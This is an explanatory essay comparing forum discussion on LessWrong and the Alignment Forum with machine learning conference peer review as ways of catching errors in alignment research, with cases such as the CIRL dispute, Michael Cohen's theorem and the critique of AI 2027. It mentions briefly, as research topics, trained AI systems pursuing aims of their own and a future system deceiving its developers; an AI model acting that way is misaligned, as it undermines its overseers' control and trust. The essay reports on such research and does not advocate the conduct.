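# Forum discussion and conference peer review as ways of catching errors in alignment research

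## How forum commentary and conference review work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and how they might come to pursue others. Researchers publish it in two main places. One is a pair of linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers can post a result at once and readers respond beneath it. The other is the large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Assigned, anonymous reviewers assess each paper, and the conference accepts or rejects it. People in the field disagree about whether the forums or the conferences find more of the errors that matter, and some doubt that either finds serious errors unless somebody reruns the experiment.

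"Forum commentary" covers both public comments under a post and critique posts, which are stand-alone posts that dispute a published result. "Conference review" means the assigned reviewers' assessment and the decision based on it.

### Posting, voting and correcting on the forums

LessWrong is a discussion site focused on rationality, and anyone can open an account. Moderators read a new user's first post or comment before it goes live. In LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators explain that they display rejected posts and comments so that users can catch their mistakes. They may reject writing that repeats reasoning errors covered in "The Sequences", a set of essays central to the site, and may ask a commenter who ignores a post's background to take the comment elsewhere. A statistician from outside the field can therefore comment, but needs to read some background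 material first.

The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong, whose team runs it on the same database. It opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) put the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members post and comment without prior review, and they can promote anything on LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Anyone else may submit a piece and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if they are rejected. The piece appears on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the decision. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. A moderator replying to the LessWrong post *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership* wrote that the team "basically never" invites people without a long record of contributions that it thinks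 are good.

Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where non-members can reply to it. Their replies appear on the Alignment Forum only if someone promotes them, so a person who reads the post there may miss an objection that is visible on LessWrong.

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score, called karma, determines how visible each one is. Votes from users who have accumulated more karma count for more. On the scale documented by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Users can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which is worth one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, ten from someone with 25,000, and at most sixteen. A few established users can therefore move a criticism to the top of a thread or push it far down.

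LessWrong encourages readers to upvote what they want to see more of. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote an objection as worth raising and still mark it as wrong. Neither vote distinguishes readers who checked the claim from those who only found it plausible.

Nobody assigns readers to a forum post, so an error draws a comment only if someone happens to read closely enough to notice it. That person writes a separate critique post when they have more to say than fits in a comment or want to reach readers outside the thread. The author has no duty to reply and no deadline. If the author accepts the point, they can edit the post, and the comments stay underneath.

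An error pointed out in a comment can be acknowledged without being corrected, as happened on the Forum's own FAQ page. A newcomer commented there that the recommended reading was out of date and had been a confusing introduction. A second commenter later said the list had become even more outdated. Replies on behalf of the site agreed that it needed updating, but the list still names the same four series of posts, so readers learn of the problem only if they scroll down to the comments.

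In the annual LessWrong Review, users nominate posts at least a year old, review them and vote on which have held up. The reviews collected in the AI Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* vary a good deal in effort. One reviewer spent about eight hours on a post and its accompanying paper, half of that rereading the paper and earlier work, and warned that the subject was outside their area. The same reviewer spent about an hour and a half on another post and paper. Authors also review their own posts, and one set out what their post about the brain had got wrong or explained poorly. Another reviewer, who had left only a mildly critical comment when a post first appeared, used the Review to argue at length that the post attacked a straw man.

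In the highest-ranked of these reviews, reviewers mostly argue over definitions, assumptions and framing. This is only weak evidence for the common view that forum readers are best at conceptual criticism, because many of the posts under review are essays with no experiments. Unlike conference review, the Review schedules a second look at posts after later work has had time to support or undermine their results. It covers only posts that one person nominates and someone else reviews.

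### From submission to publication at a conference

Authors submit conference papers by a fixed deadline. NeurIPS (2026) allowed up to nine pages of main text for its 2026 meeting, plus references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. Authors remove their names from everything they submit, including code. The organisers can reject a paper without review, for instance if it reveals who wrote it.

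Reviewers are mostly other machine learning researchers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that organisers match reviewers to submissions. Software compares the text of a submission with each reviewer's record, and reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read. Declared conflicts of interest, such as recent co-authorship, rule out some pairings. The three conferences handle their reviewing, including this matching, on the OpenReview website. Each paper also gets an area chair, a more senior volunteer who oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision.

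Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors are not told each other's names. This anonymity is partial because all three conferences let authors post the same paper publicly under their own names. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for such versions but does not disqualify a reviewer who comes across one.

The reviewer then writes an assessment and scores the paper. NeurIPS reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from one to four, the paper overall from one to six, and their own confidence from one to five. The ICML form is similar, with "soundness" in place of quality. ICML asks reviewers to check whether the experiments test the stated hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results, which covers conceptual faults as well as statistical ones.

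Reviewers largely decide how deeply to check a paper. On the five-point confidence scale that both conferences use, a reviewer who chooses three, "fairly confident", may not have checked the mathematics or other details carefully. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, which includes the code and data, and its guidelines for theory papers do not expect them to verify every line of a proof. Reviewers may also re-run an experiment, by running the submitted code or rebuilding the experiment, to see whether the result holds, but the procedure does not require this. NeurIPS advises reviewers who run submitted code to use an isolated environment for security.

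The authors then write a reply, called the rebuttal. In 2026 NeurIPS added a step before the rebuttal, described in its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026). The area chair first reads the reviews and writes a short summary telling the authors which concerns are critical, such as a possibly incorrect proof or a missing comparison with an existing method. Authors don't have to address the other concerns. This should make the exchange more focused, but it also makes a misjudgement by the area chair more harmful, because authors are much less likely to answer an objection left out of the summary.

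Authors and reviewers then discuss the paper in writing, and afterwards the reviewers and area chair confer without the authors. NeurIPS authors may report new results in their replies but cannot submit a revised paper during this period. ICML limits the exchange to a rebuttal, a reviewer follow-up and an author follow-up, each of at most 5,000 characters. ICLR raises its page limit for the discussion phase, which gives authors room to add their answers to the paper.

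The area chair weighs the reviews, the replies and the paper, and recommends acceptance or rejection. At NeurIPS, a more senior chair also goes through the decisions. Scores inform the outcome but don't determine it. However, an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must justify that as thoroughly as a full review would. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. It accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%, and authors withdrew another 5,042. After acceptance, authors prepare a final version, which NeurIPS expects them to update in response to the discussion. NeurIPS allows only minor changes after the conference, and only for a short time.

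The three conferences differ most in what outsiders can see and whether they can take part. In 2026, ICML began publishing the originally submitted version of a paper alongside the final one, so anyone can see what changed. ICLR is the most open of the three. Under its 2025 rules, anyone logged in to OpenReview could comment publicly on a paper during review.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
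|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of accepted papers | Public after the decision | Public after the decision, with the original submission | Public during the discussion and afterwards |
| Rejected papers | Private unless the authors opt in | Private unless the authors opt in | Public, with authors' names |
| Comments from outsiders | No stage for them | No stage for them | Open until 28 November 2025 |

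The date in the last row marks a breach in which a fault in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone then used public comments to identify the reviewers of 600 papers. ICLR, the one conference with something like forum commentary built into its procedure, deleted those comments and froze public commenting partway through the 2026 round (ICLR, 2025). It also returned all reviews to their state before the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to judge where the interrupted discussion would have led.

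### Kinds of error

Whether a reader can find an error depends on where the error sits. Take an invented study, in which a team trains a chatbot by a new method and reports that it has become more honest. The study could go wrong in any of these ways:

- An implementation error is a fault in code or data handling that makes the experiment differ from its description. Here, the scoring script counts an empty reply as an honest one, and the new chatbot gives more empty replies.
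- A statistical or methodological error is a fault in design, sampling, controls, measurement or inference from the numbers. Here, the team asked each chatbot only 50 questions, and the new one gave 37 honest answers to the old one's 35, a gap that chance could easily produce.
- A conceptual error is a fault in what the authors define, assume or conclude, and it can remain even when every number is right. Here, the team defined an honest answer as a true one, so a chatbot that knows more facts scores higher however willing it is to lie.

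Readers can't find the faulty script from the paper alone and need the code or the raw replies. If the authors report the sample size, a reader who knows some statistics will notice the small sample. Spotting the bad definition takes no data, but the reader needs to have thought about what it would mean for a machine to be honest.

The line between methodological and conceptual errors can blur, since a poor measure may come from careless design or from a confused idea of what it measures. Other people also classify errors differently. Khuong and colleagues include slides that class a false conclusion from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled, as a conceptual or logical error. Under the definitions above, it is a statistical error because the fault lies in the inference from the numbers.

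### What counts as catching an error

Colleagues often help forum authors catch errors before a result first appears in public, and this help leaves little trace. One contributor to the LessWrong Review regretted how much careful discussion stays in private documents. Conference reviewers can catch errors this early only when the authors wait for the decision before making the paper public.

Nearly all forum commentary comes after a result has been released, so any errors it catches are already in circulation. The same is true of much conference review, since a paper may have been online for months before a reviewer reads it.

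In the most demanding sense, catching an error means that readers of the original see the correction. A forum author can achieve this with an edit at the top of the post, and a comment directly below will reach some readers. A critique published as a separate post may never reach them. Conference reviews can be even less visible. Suppose a NeurIPS reviewer finds a fatal flaw in a paper that is already online, and the area chair rejects it. The conference has kept the error out of its proceedings, but the online copy still contains it, and readers can't see the objection unless the authors opt to publish the reviews.

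Many alignment results go through both forum discussion and conference review. Usually a preprint, which is a paper put online without review, appears with a forum post that summarises it, and a conference paper follows some months later. For example, one researcher wrote a LessWrong Review entry on both the post and the later paper from their study of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

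The conferences permit this sequence but limit publicity. ICML forbids authors to advertise a work as an ICML submission while it is under review, and NeurIPS may treat aggressive promotion as a breach of anonymity. The rules also keep forum readers and conference reviewers apart. A NeurIPS reviewer who follows them will not search for the preprint, so is unlikely to find a critique post about it. NeurIPS and ICML reviewers must keep their objections confidential while the forum discussion is going on. During this period, the authors are often the only people who have read both the comments and the reviews, so whether a fault found in one place gets fixed in the other depends mostly on them.

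## The case for forum commentary

The Alignment Forum's founders expected it to serve the purpose of a journal. In the launch announcement of October 2018, which the EA Forum's entry attributes to Oliver Habryka and colleagues, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or conference. With the internet available, they preferred an online forum, which they thought capable of "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They made this forecast after only a few months of open testing and gave no evidence about how many errors the site's readers would find.

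Forum commentary is plausibly faster than peer review, since a reader can reply on the day a result appears. The claim that it is also more comprehensive needs an argument, which supporters have made piecemeal. They hold that only a reader who knows what problem a result should help solve can see a conceptual error in it. Conferences recruit reviewers from all of machine learning, where few people know the problems of alignment. Forum readers know these problems, choose the posts that interest them, and can keep arguing long after a conference would have made its decision.

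### Knowing what a result is for

A dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) shows why familiarity with the problem might matter. In a 2016 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues modelled a person and a robot as partners in a game. Only the person knows the goal, so the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell meant this as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems, not as a solution to alignment.

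Lawrence Chan, who worked at the same research centre, recalled that conference reviewers often missed this. They treated one later paper about the framework as though it proposed an algorithm, so they judged it harshly. Chan also remembered reviewers of a different paper, which Chan had worked on, asking what it contributed if it contained no new algorithm. These are an author's memories of unwelcome reviews, and they describe reviewers objecting to the wrong thing rather than overlooking an error. However, a reviewer who has mistaken a paper's purpose is unlikely to notice if the paper fails to achieve it.

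Hadfield-Menell said forum readers misunderstood the same work. In a Twitter exchange with Habryka, he complained that people from LessWrong kept trying to persuade him that CIRL would not solve alignment, although he had never said it would. Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought the critics were answering Russell, who had promoted the idea in much stronger terms. Chan guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper.

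Hadfield-Menell never posted about CIRL on LessWrong, and many of the arguments he described took place in person, so his case is an imperfect test of comment threads. But the people who misread him knew the alignment problem well. They may even have misread him for that reason, because they asked whether CIRL solved the whole problem when the paper had a narrower aim.

### Who reviews at conferences

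Chan's experience fits a wider complaint that conferences lack suitable reviewers for some alignment work. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal posted on the Alignment Forum, assumes that most conference reviews focus on short-term relevance to machine learning, with little attention to safety. It names two works as hard to place at such venues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about trained systems that end up pursuing aims of their own, and *Logical Induction* is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

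In *An Alignment Journal*, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned alignment journal, similarly attribute gaps in how alignment research is reviewed partly to a lack of appropriate reviewers. They plan to start with theoretical and conceptual work because researchers often say that conferences serve it badly.

Other parts of AI have the same difficulty. In *Strengthening Subcommunities*, Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022) argue that as AI conferences have grown, specialised areas can no longer get work judged by the criteria that matter to them. They propose letting these smaller communities run their own reviewing and publication. Specialists would then assess the work, and an editor could make sure that somebody read each paper. The argument therefore supports specialist review, but not necessarily open comment threads.

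*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives some idea of what conference reviewers are used to seeing. Of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% appeared at venues for machine learning or language processing. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Almost all relied on automated measurements, and very few addressed catastrophic risks. A reviewer used to such papers may be poorly prepared to assess a theoretical argument about how a future system might deceive its developers. The figures don't show whether reviewers rejected such arguments or authors never submitted them.

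The same count also weakens the complaint that informed reviewers are in short supply. Many reviewers are also authors, so hundreds of safety papers a year should produce a good number of reviewers who know the field. A commenter on the journal proposal predicted this when there were only about ten such papers a year. The commenter thought reviewers assigned under new safety keywords were already neutral or mildly sympathetic on average, though work like *Logical Induction* remained very hard to publish. The shortage is probably worst for theory and conceptual arguments, and much less serious for interpretability.

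### The gatekeeping complaint

Some researchers doubt that assigned reviewers help much, even within their own subject. In the discussion under *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a commenter with a few peer-reviewed physics papers wrote that referees had made only one useful remark, about a typo in an equation. The commenter described the rest as gatekeeping and considered that the main function of peer review. Other physicists seemed to have had the same experience.

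This criticism is one person's impression of physics journals, and the commenter later softened it. Others had reported that peer review sometimes worked well. The commenter could also imagine putting more effort into a requested review than into a public comment on a blog post, which is a point in favour of assigned review.

Another commenter explained why authors might find reviews so unhelpful. Academic review is mainly a form of quality control, so the feedback tends to be narrow. The most valuable feedback suggests combining ideas into something new, and authors are more likely to receive it in comment threads or on shared drafts. This is a good reason to post work on a forum, but it has little to do with catching errors. A referee who only rejected flawed papers would catch many errors while giving authors almost nothing they could use.

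The participants also disagreed about how good forum feedback is. One, who had published in specialised journals such as *Health Security*, thought it far-fetched that an alignment journal would provide deeper review than the forums and informal discussion already did. The proposal's author replied that Alignment Forum posts rarely received feedback as deep as a peer review. The most useful recent paper review the author could name came from an organised process on LessWrong rather than from a reader who happened to see the paper.

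### Writing for specialists

In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, urged alignment researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* lists the reasons such researchers gave him for not doing so: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

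In a long reply to Krueger, one researcher separated three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. The researcher agreed that the last was worth some effort, but said academics like Krueger were already doing it all the time. The reply argued that, for some projects, getting a paper into a conference could halve how much of the other two activities got done. The loss would be greater still if the prospect of publication changed what people chose to study.

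The researcher compared alignment to climate modelling, arguing that climate modellers should spend most of their time improving their models with each other, in their own technical language, and leave most of the public explanation to others. An alignment researcher who wanted to reach machine learning researchers could write a blog post without jargon, which would take far less time than a paper.

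On this view, critics on a forum already share the background and can go straight to the step they dispute, while a conference author first has to explain why the problem exists. That could well help catch conceptual errors. But the reply was a defence of how researchers spend their time, and its author did not claim that specialists catch more of one another's mistakes.

Someone who wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets objected that forum authors easily mistake their work for progress, and that reviewers would quickly "demolish" some of it as incomplete or as a repeat of research the author had never heard of. An outsider to the field gave the example of LessWrong users discussing "semiotic physics" as though nobody had thought of it before, when the outsider understood it as applying the study of complex dynamics to language models. Readers who know mainly the forum's own literature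 are unlikely to notice when a post overlooks earlier research from elsewhere.

### Readers who choose what to read

Forum readers choose which posts to comment on, and this may produce better criticism than assigning reviewers does. The new journal's founders, in their fuller plans, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, describe conference reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They regard a reader's own interest in a paper as a powerful source of useful reviews and a major advantage of forums.

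Readers' interests therefore matter a great deal. Before launching the Alignment Forum, its founders asked the people they had invited what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. On a five-point scale, where four meant a post every week or two, they gave 4.4 to new theoretical research, 4.2 to new machine learning research, and 4.1 to informal discussion of methods, background assumptions and the reasons for pursuing particular research agendas. The last score is encouraging for conceptual criticism, which often begins with a background assumption. However, none of the eight kinds of post in the survey was a check of somebody else's result, so the survey did not measure how much these readers wanted to check results.

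Forum attention is also uneven. The journal's founders say that a few papers on the forums get deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks expert review. They add that trends and hype can misdirect attention. A conference assigns reviewers to dull papers as well as exciting ones, although it can't make them read carefully.

Readers who choose a post because it interests them may also share its author's assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned that the community could settle into a single way of thinking. Transformer praises the forums for detailed, good-faith discussion rarely seen in traditional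 venues, but warns that people in such a small social world could mistake groupthink for truth. The Alignment Forum's selective membership may add to this risk.

One supporter of better reviewing questioned whether alignment researchers get enough criticism by sending drafts to colleagues. Criticism from someone who thinks differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to absorb, so authors tend to seek less of it than they need. Informed readers could miss conceptual errors that come from assumptions they share with the author. Their knowledge helps most when they disagree with one another, as supporters of rival research agendas often do.

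### Discussion after publication

A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong argued that other sciences should copy the Alignment Forum. Experts discuss journal articles in private, so most of their analysis never reaches other readers, whereas everyone can learn from the comments under a blog post. The neuroscientist considered it an "insane slowdown" to wait for formal review before getting any reaction. Rigour, mathematical or otherwise, was treated as a separate issue, which sites could handle by tagging long, careful work differently from quick write-ups.

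A comment thread gives critics time to think. They can post an objection directly under the original post a year later, long after a conference's reviewers have finished. But interest fades quickly. In the discussion of the journal proposal, one researcher described going months without reading the Alignment Forum, to avoid distraction, and then having little motivation to comment on a post that was two months old. Few people may still be reading when someone posts a good objection late. The annual LessWrong Review revives interest in only some of the older posts.

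### Errors and research directions

Much of the forum commentary that supporters value is about whether a line of research is worthwhile. For example, a reader might object that a model's assumptions are too unrealistic to matter. Such objections can be valuable, but readers can often make them without studying the result closely. Making one is different from finding a conceptual error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the model's assumptions or that the authors have described too broadly.

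Hadfield-Menell said that an economist had posted a model on LessWrong showing what would follow if a certain assumption held. Readers kept telling the economist that the assumption was false, and nobody engaged with the theory itself. The story is weak evidence because Hadfield-Menell withheld the details to protect the economist's identity, and Habryka doubted that it was representative. Habryka also thought LessWrong was unusually good at distinguishing a conditional claim from a claim that its premise is true.

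The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen published a theorem at a leading conference on AI theory. He summarised it as proving that a certain agent will not aim to kill everyone if one of its parameters is high enough. In an exchange on the EA Forum, he complained that the community had barely reacted, pointing out that the accompanying Alignment Forum post had 22 upvotes and a single comment.

Rubi Hudson, whose replies appear in *All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*, answered that the summary left out important conditions, such as that someone could build such an agent and that its initial beliefs included the true account of the world. Hudson thought that assumptions like these greatly reduced the theorem's relevance. Hudson also wrote that the theorem required a human mentor with access to the truth about the universe. Cohen replied that it assumed nothing about the mentor, who could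 be a two-year-old. Hudson added a note saying that Cohen disputed this, but stood by the claim, arguing that the system would be only as safe as its mentor. Cohen replied that a corollary of the theorem refuted this.

Hudson's comment judged the theorem's relevance and also made a claim about its assumptions that anyone could check against the paper. It was the most upvoted comment on Cohen's post, but the votes don't show whether readers were endorsing the judgement, the claim or both. Familiarity with alignment helped Hudson ask whether the assumptions mattered in practice. Readers had to go back to the proof to settle what the theorem required of the mentor, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah has doubted that forum commenters are good at engaging with such detail.

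Arguments over research direction can also crowd out closer criticism. One LessWrong commenter observed that researchers with different agendas often see fundamental obstacles in one another's work, and suggested discussing those objections in a separate place instead of repeating them under every post about, for example, CIRL. That would leave more room under each post to examine the result itself.

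The amount of debate about CIRL is good evidence that forum readers argue at length about what is worth studying. Showing that they catch conceptual errors would require cases in which conference reviewers accepted a paper and a forum reader then showed that its conclusion did not follow.

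## The case for conference review

Supporters of conference review think that forum users argue at length about what is worth studying but leave the details of results unchecked. They argue mainly that forum commenters miss statistical and methodological errors because nobody is obliged to look for them. Testing this would require counting the errors that each process misses, but they mostly argue from experience.

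### Judging importance and judging details

The most detailed exchange on the subject took place under the post *Review AI Alignment posts*, in which a member of the LessWrong team invited researchers to treat that year's LessWrong Review as a trial of peer review for alignment. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. In an earlier, smaller experiment, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed posts themselves to see what peer review in the field might look like.

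The invitation cited conversations with the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris as evidence that people wanted more reviewing. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He thought a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. Shlegeris agreed. Shah mostly pictured reviewers repeating old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, and he would have found comments on the details more useful.

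Another commenter suggested a review form with two sections. The first would cover how important the work was and whether it addressed a core problem of alignment. The second would cover the details, including any methodological flaws. The commenter's impression was that academic reviewers discuss both, while people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum write a lot about importance and little about the details.

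Shah thought academic reviewers put most of their effort into the second. They usually judge importance quickly, by checking that a paper tackles a problem the field already recognises and doesn't repeat earlier work. Some reviewers do dismiss a paper as insignificant and stop there, but researchers generally consider that a bad review unless the reviewer justifies it well. The quick check works poorly when the field hasn't yet recognised the problem, as may have happened with the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Lawrence Chan remembered.

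Shah predicted, without much confidence, that forum reviewers would not engage well with details. Commenters on the two sites didn't seem very good at this, and typical commenters didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper in that field. The second reason depends on who comments, so it may have weakened as more people with machine learning training joined alignment research.

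He said he wanted detailed reviews because readers can more easily decide how far to change their minds when someone else has pointed out where a paper's evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks. Reviews of a work's importance didn't help him in this way, because they usually repeated arguments he already knew.

### Different mistakes

One participant objected that Shah had set too high a standard for reviewers, because they only have to notice problems the authors missed. They therefore need "only tend to make different mistakes, not fewer mistakes". Shah agreed that he had overstated his point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch issues.

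After this concession, Shah's prediction rests mainly on his impression of existing comments. The objection gives some support to conference review, although the person who raised it was defending review on the forum. Reviewers from elsewhere in machine learning are less likely to share an alignment researcher's assumptions, so they should make fewer of the same mistakes. The commenter who proposed the two-section form wasn't sure how much this helps. Someone who works on abstract theories of agency might have little to say about the details of an interpretability paper, but outsiders might find some faults in the details more easily.

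Raymond Arnold, of the LessWrong team, thought Shah and Shlegeris were being self-defeating. They presumably believed they reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves. Arnold guessed they were busy and didn't expect a review to accomplish much. He argued that one thoughtful review is useful even if few other people write any.

Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews as forum comments in the previous six months. But the research he was more optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and he gave the authors feedback on those privately. Making that feedback public might take ten times as much work, he said, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

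Shah could judge the details and often did, but other readers rarely saw his assessments. This is a better argument for assigned review than his doubts about commenters. A conference gives a reviewer like him a particular paper and a deadline, and he can write mainly for the authors and the area chair. Shah's habits also show that authors can get informed criticism without submitting to a conference if they know the right people.

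Another participant in the thread thought LessWrong was probably worse for AI safety research than academic publishing. They proposed adding structured reviews with required sections to the Alignment Forum, and ranking research by the reviewers' ratings instead of by votes. The AI safety researcher Seb Farquhar listed "catches some errors" as one advantage of academic-style review, but he also listed slowness, a shortage of alignment experts and low effort as faults of existing venues.

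### Writing for strangers

David Krueger's argument for publishing at machine learning conferences is about what authors do before any reviewer sees the paper. He thought academic standards of presentation and rigour were valuable, though he partly agreed with several people who replied to his 2023 post that they were hoops to jump through. One supporter said writing for academics encourages authors to state their key claims clearly, and formally where possible. A contributor who wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets reported having to think more clearly for the reviewed work.

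Vague writing makes errors harder to find. One commenter showed LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning, some of whom replied that the work wasn't connected closely enough to code and mathematics for them to judge it. They couldn't even say it was wrong, because they weren't sure what it meant. A forum reader who already knows the author's vocabulary may supply the missing meaning without noticing.

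Krueger also made a suggestion he called cynical, that researchers who stay out of academic venues don't have to worry that someone with more skill and experience will "trash" their work. Others replied that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, and that researchers who said publishing took too much time probably meant it. Krueger said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, but thought their incentives were worth considering. Although anyone can read the forum, an able critic still needs a reason to do so.

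Clearer writing doesn't necessarily require conference review, though. A commenter with an academic background who now worked in mainstream machine learning often found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers. But they also called conference reviewing in the field "atrocious" and complained that academics often write to impress a reviewer instead of being open about what they achieved. They advised researchers to write a proper paper and put it online without submitting it. The contributor who published in both kinds of outlet agreed that this brings many of the benefits of submitting, but said it brings less feedback. Much of the gain in clarity may therefore come from the form of a paper, and reviewers may mainly add pressure to fill gaps that authors would otherwise leave.

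### Why votes and comments might not be enough

Michael Cohen made a broader case for peer review in the EA Forum post where he complained about the reception of his theorem. He called high-prestige peer review the best institution ever invented for "collaborative truth-seeking". He did not think comments and votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum counted as peer review.

Cohen suggested several reasons but said he didn't know which of them mattered. Commenters are not experts, and authors take their concerns less seriously because they can't prevent publication. If an author and a commenter still disagree after six rounds of replies, the post stands and nobody reads the debate. The community also takes for granted some propositions that nobody has defended rigorously enough to satisfy outsiders.

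Cohen's main example of something the forums had let through was a conceptual claim, that sufficiently advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought AI safety researchers widely accepted it, but he said no peer-reviewed paper or academic book argued for it. In his view, this was because the claim is probably false and the community had never demanded enough rigour to find out. He said such a belief could spread in stages: someone writes a post that makes it intuitive, others call it worth looking into, the repetition makes it seem plausible, and researchers then start work that assumes it is true.

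If Cohen was right, familiarity with alignment had helped a conceptual error persist. That would count against the usual view that forums are good at catching conceptual errors and conferences at catching methodological ones. But he didn't refute the claim in the post, and a missing paper could simply mean that nobody had taken the trouble to write one. He also acknowledged that he hadn't shown much of the unreviewed work in AI safety to be wrong.

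He rested his case mainly on conventional wisdom. Many communities have tried to design good ways of finding the truth, and he thought peer review had spread to every academic discipline. Governments also rely on it when they can. One critic replied that an institution can become established without being good at finding the truth, and that peer review developed before modern tools for communicating and searching for information. The first objection is strong because the popularity of peer review doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

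Cohen also defined peer review to include agreement among everyone with the expertise to understand a piece of work, such as the acceptance of general relativity. By that definition, a thorough debate among experts on a forum might qualify too. His argument supports expert scrutiny in general more than it supports machine learning conference procedure.

Other EA Forum contributors compared peer-reviewed research with blog posts and judged the research usually better. They may well be right, but authors tend to put more work into papers than posts, so papers could be more accurate on average even if reviewers never found a mistake.

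### The AI 2027 forecast

Both sides can point to a 2025 dispute over *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published it with research appendices and simulation code. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, although some saw only parts of it.

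On 19 June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who disclaimed expertise in AI, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The post disputed the forecast's estimate of when AI will be able to do a human researcher's coding work thirty times as fast and as cheaply. At first titotal was happy to dismiss the forecast and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, so titotal examined the model and its code in spare time.

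One of the two methods in the model starts from a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters used a rate of 80% and started from a horizon of 15 minutes. They gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is then:

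4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large *n* becomes, the total never reaches 45 months. The curve therefore goes to infinity within four years, whatever horizon it starts from. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested something similar by changing the simulation's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

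The critic accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and noted that the model switches to another method once it reaches a threshold. But the critic objected that the forecasters had too little evidence for choosing this curve. They had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model, and had ignored the uncertainty in the starting horizon. Besides these methodological errors, the write-up misrepresented parts of the code, so readers who relied on it would have misunderstood what the simulation did.

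One of the forecasters' arguments for accelerating progress actually implied slower progress. They argued that companies now seemed to release models sooner after finishing them. But if older models had waited longer for release, the time between finishing the old and new models was longer than the release dates suggest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove this argument. He had checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, and had already released an updated model that included uncertainty about the 10% figure. He and titotal still disagreed about method.

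The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the critique as "excellent" in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, read Cowen as arguing that the group should have submitted the forecast to a journal, and was baffled by the idea. Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique's substance, but thought its standard for matching past data was sometimes too strict.

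A reader replied to Mowshowitz that a journal would have obtained this kind of careful review before publication, from people an editor had chosen independently of the authors. The editor could then have decided whether the revisions were sufficient. The forecasters had accepted only some of the criticisms, and the reader couldn't find clear reasons why they had ignored others. The reader argued that far fewer people would read the critique than the forecast, and that many would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume the forecasters knew what they were talking about. The reader added that people can still publish critiques of peer-reviewed work.

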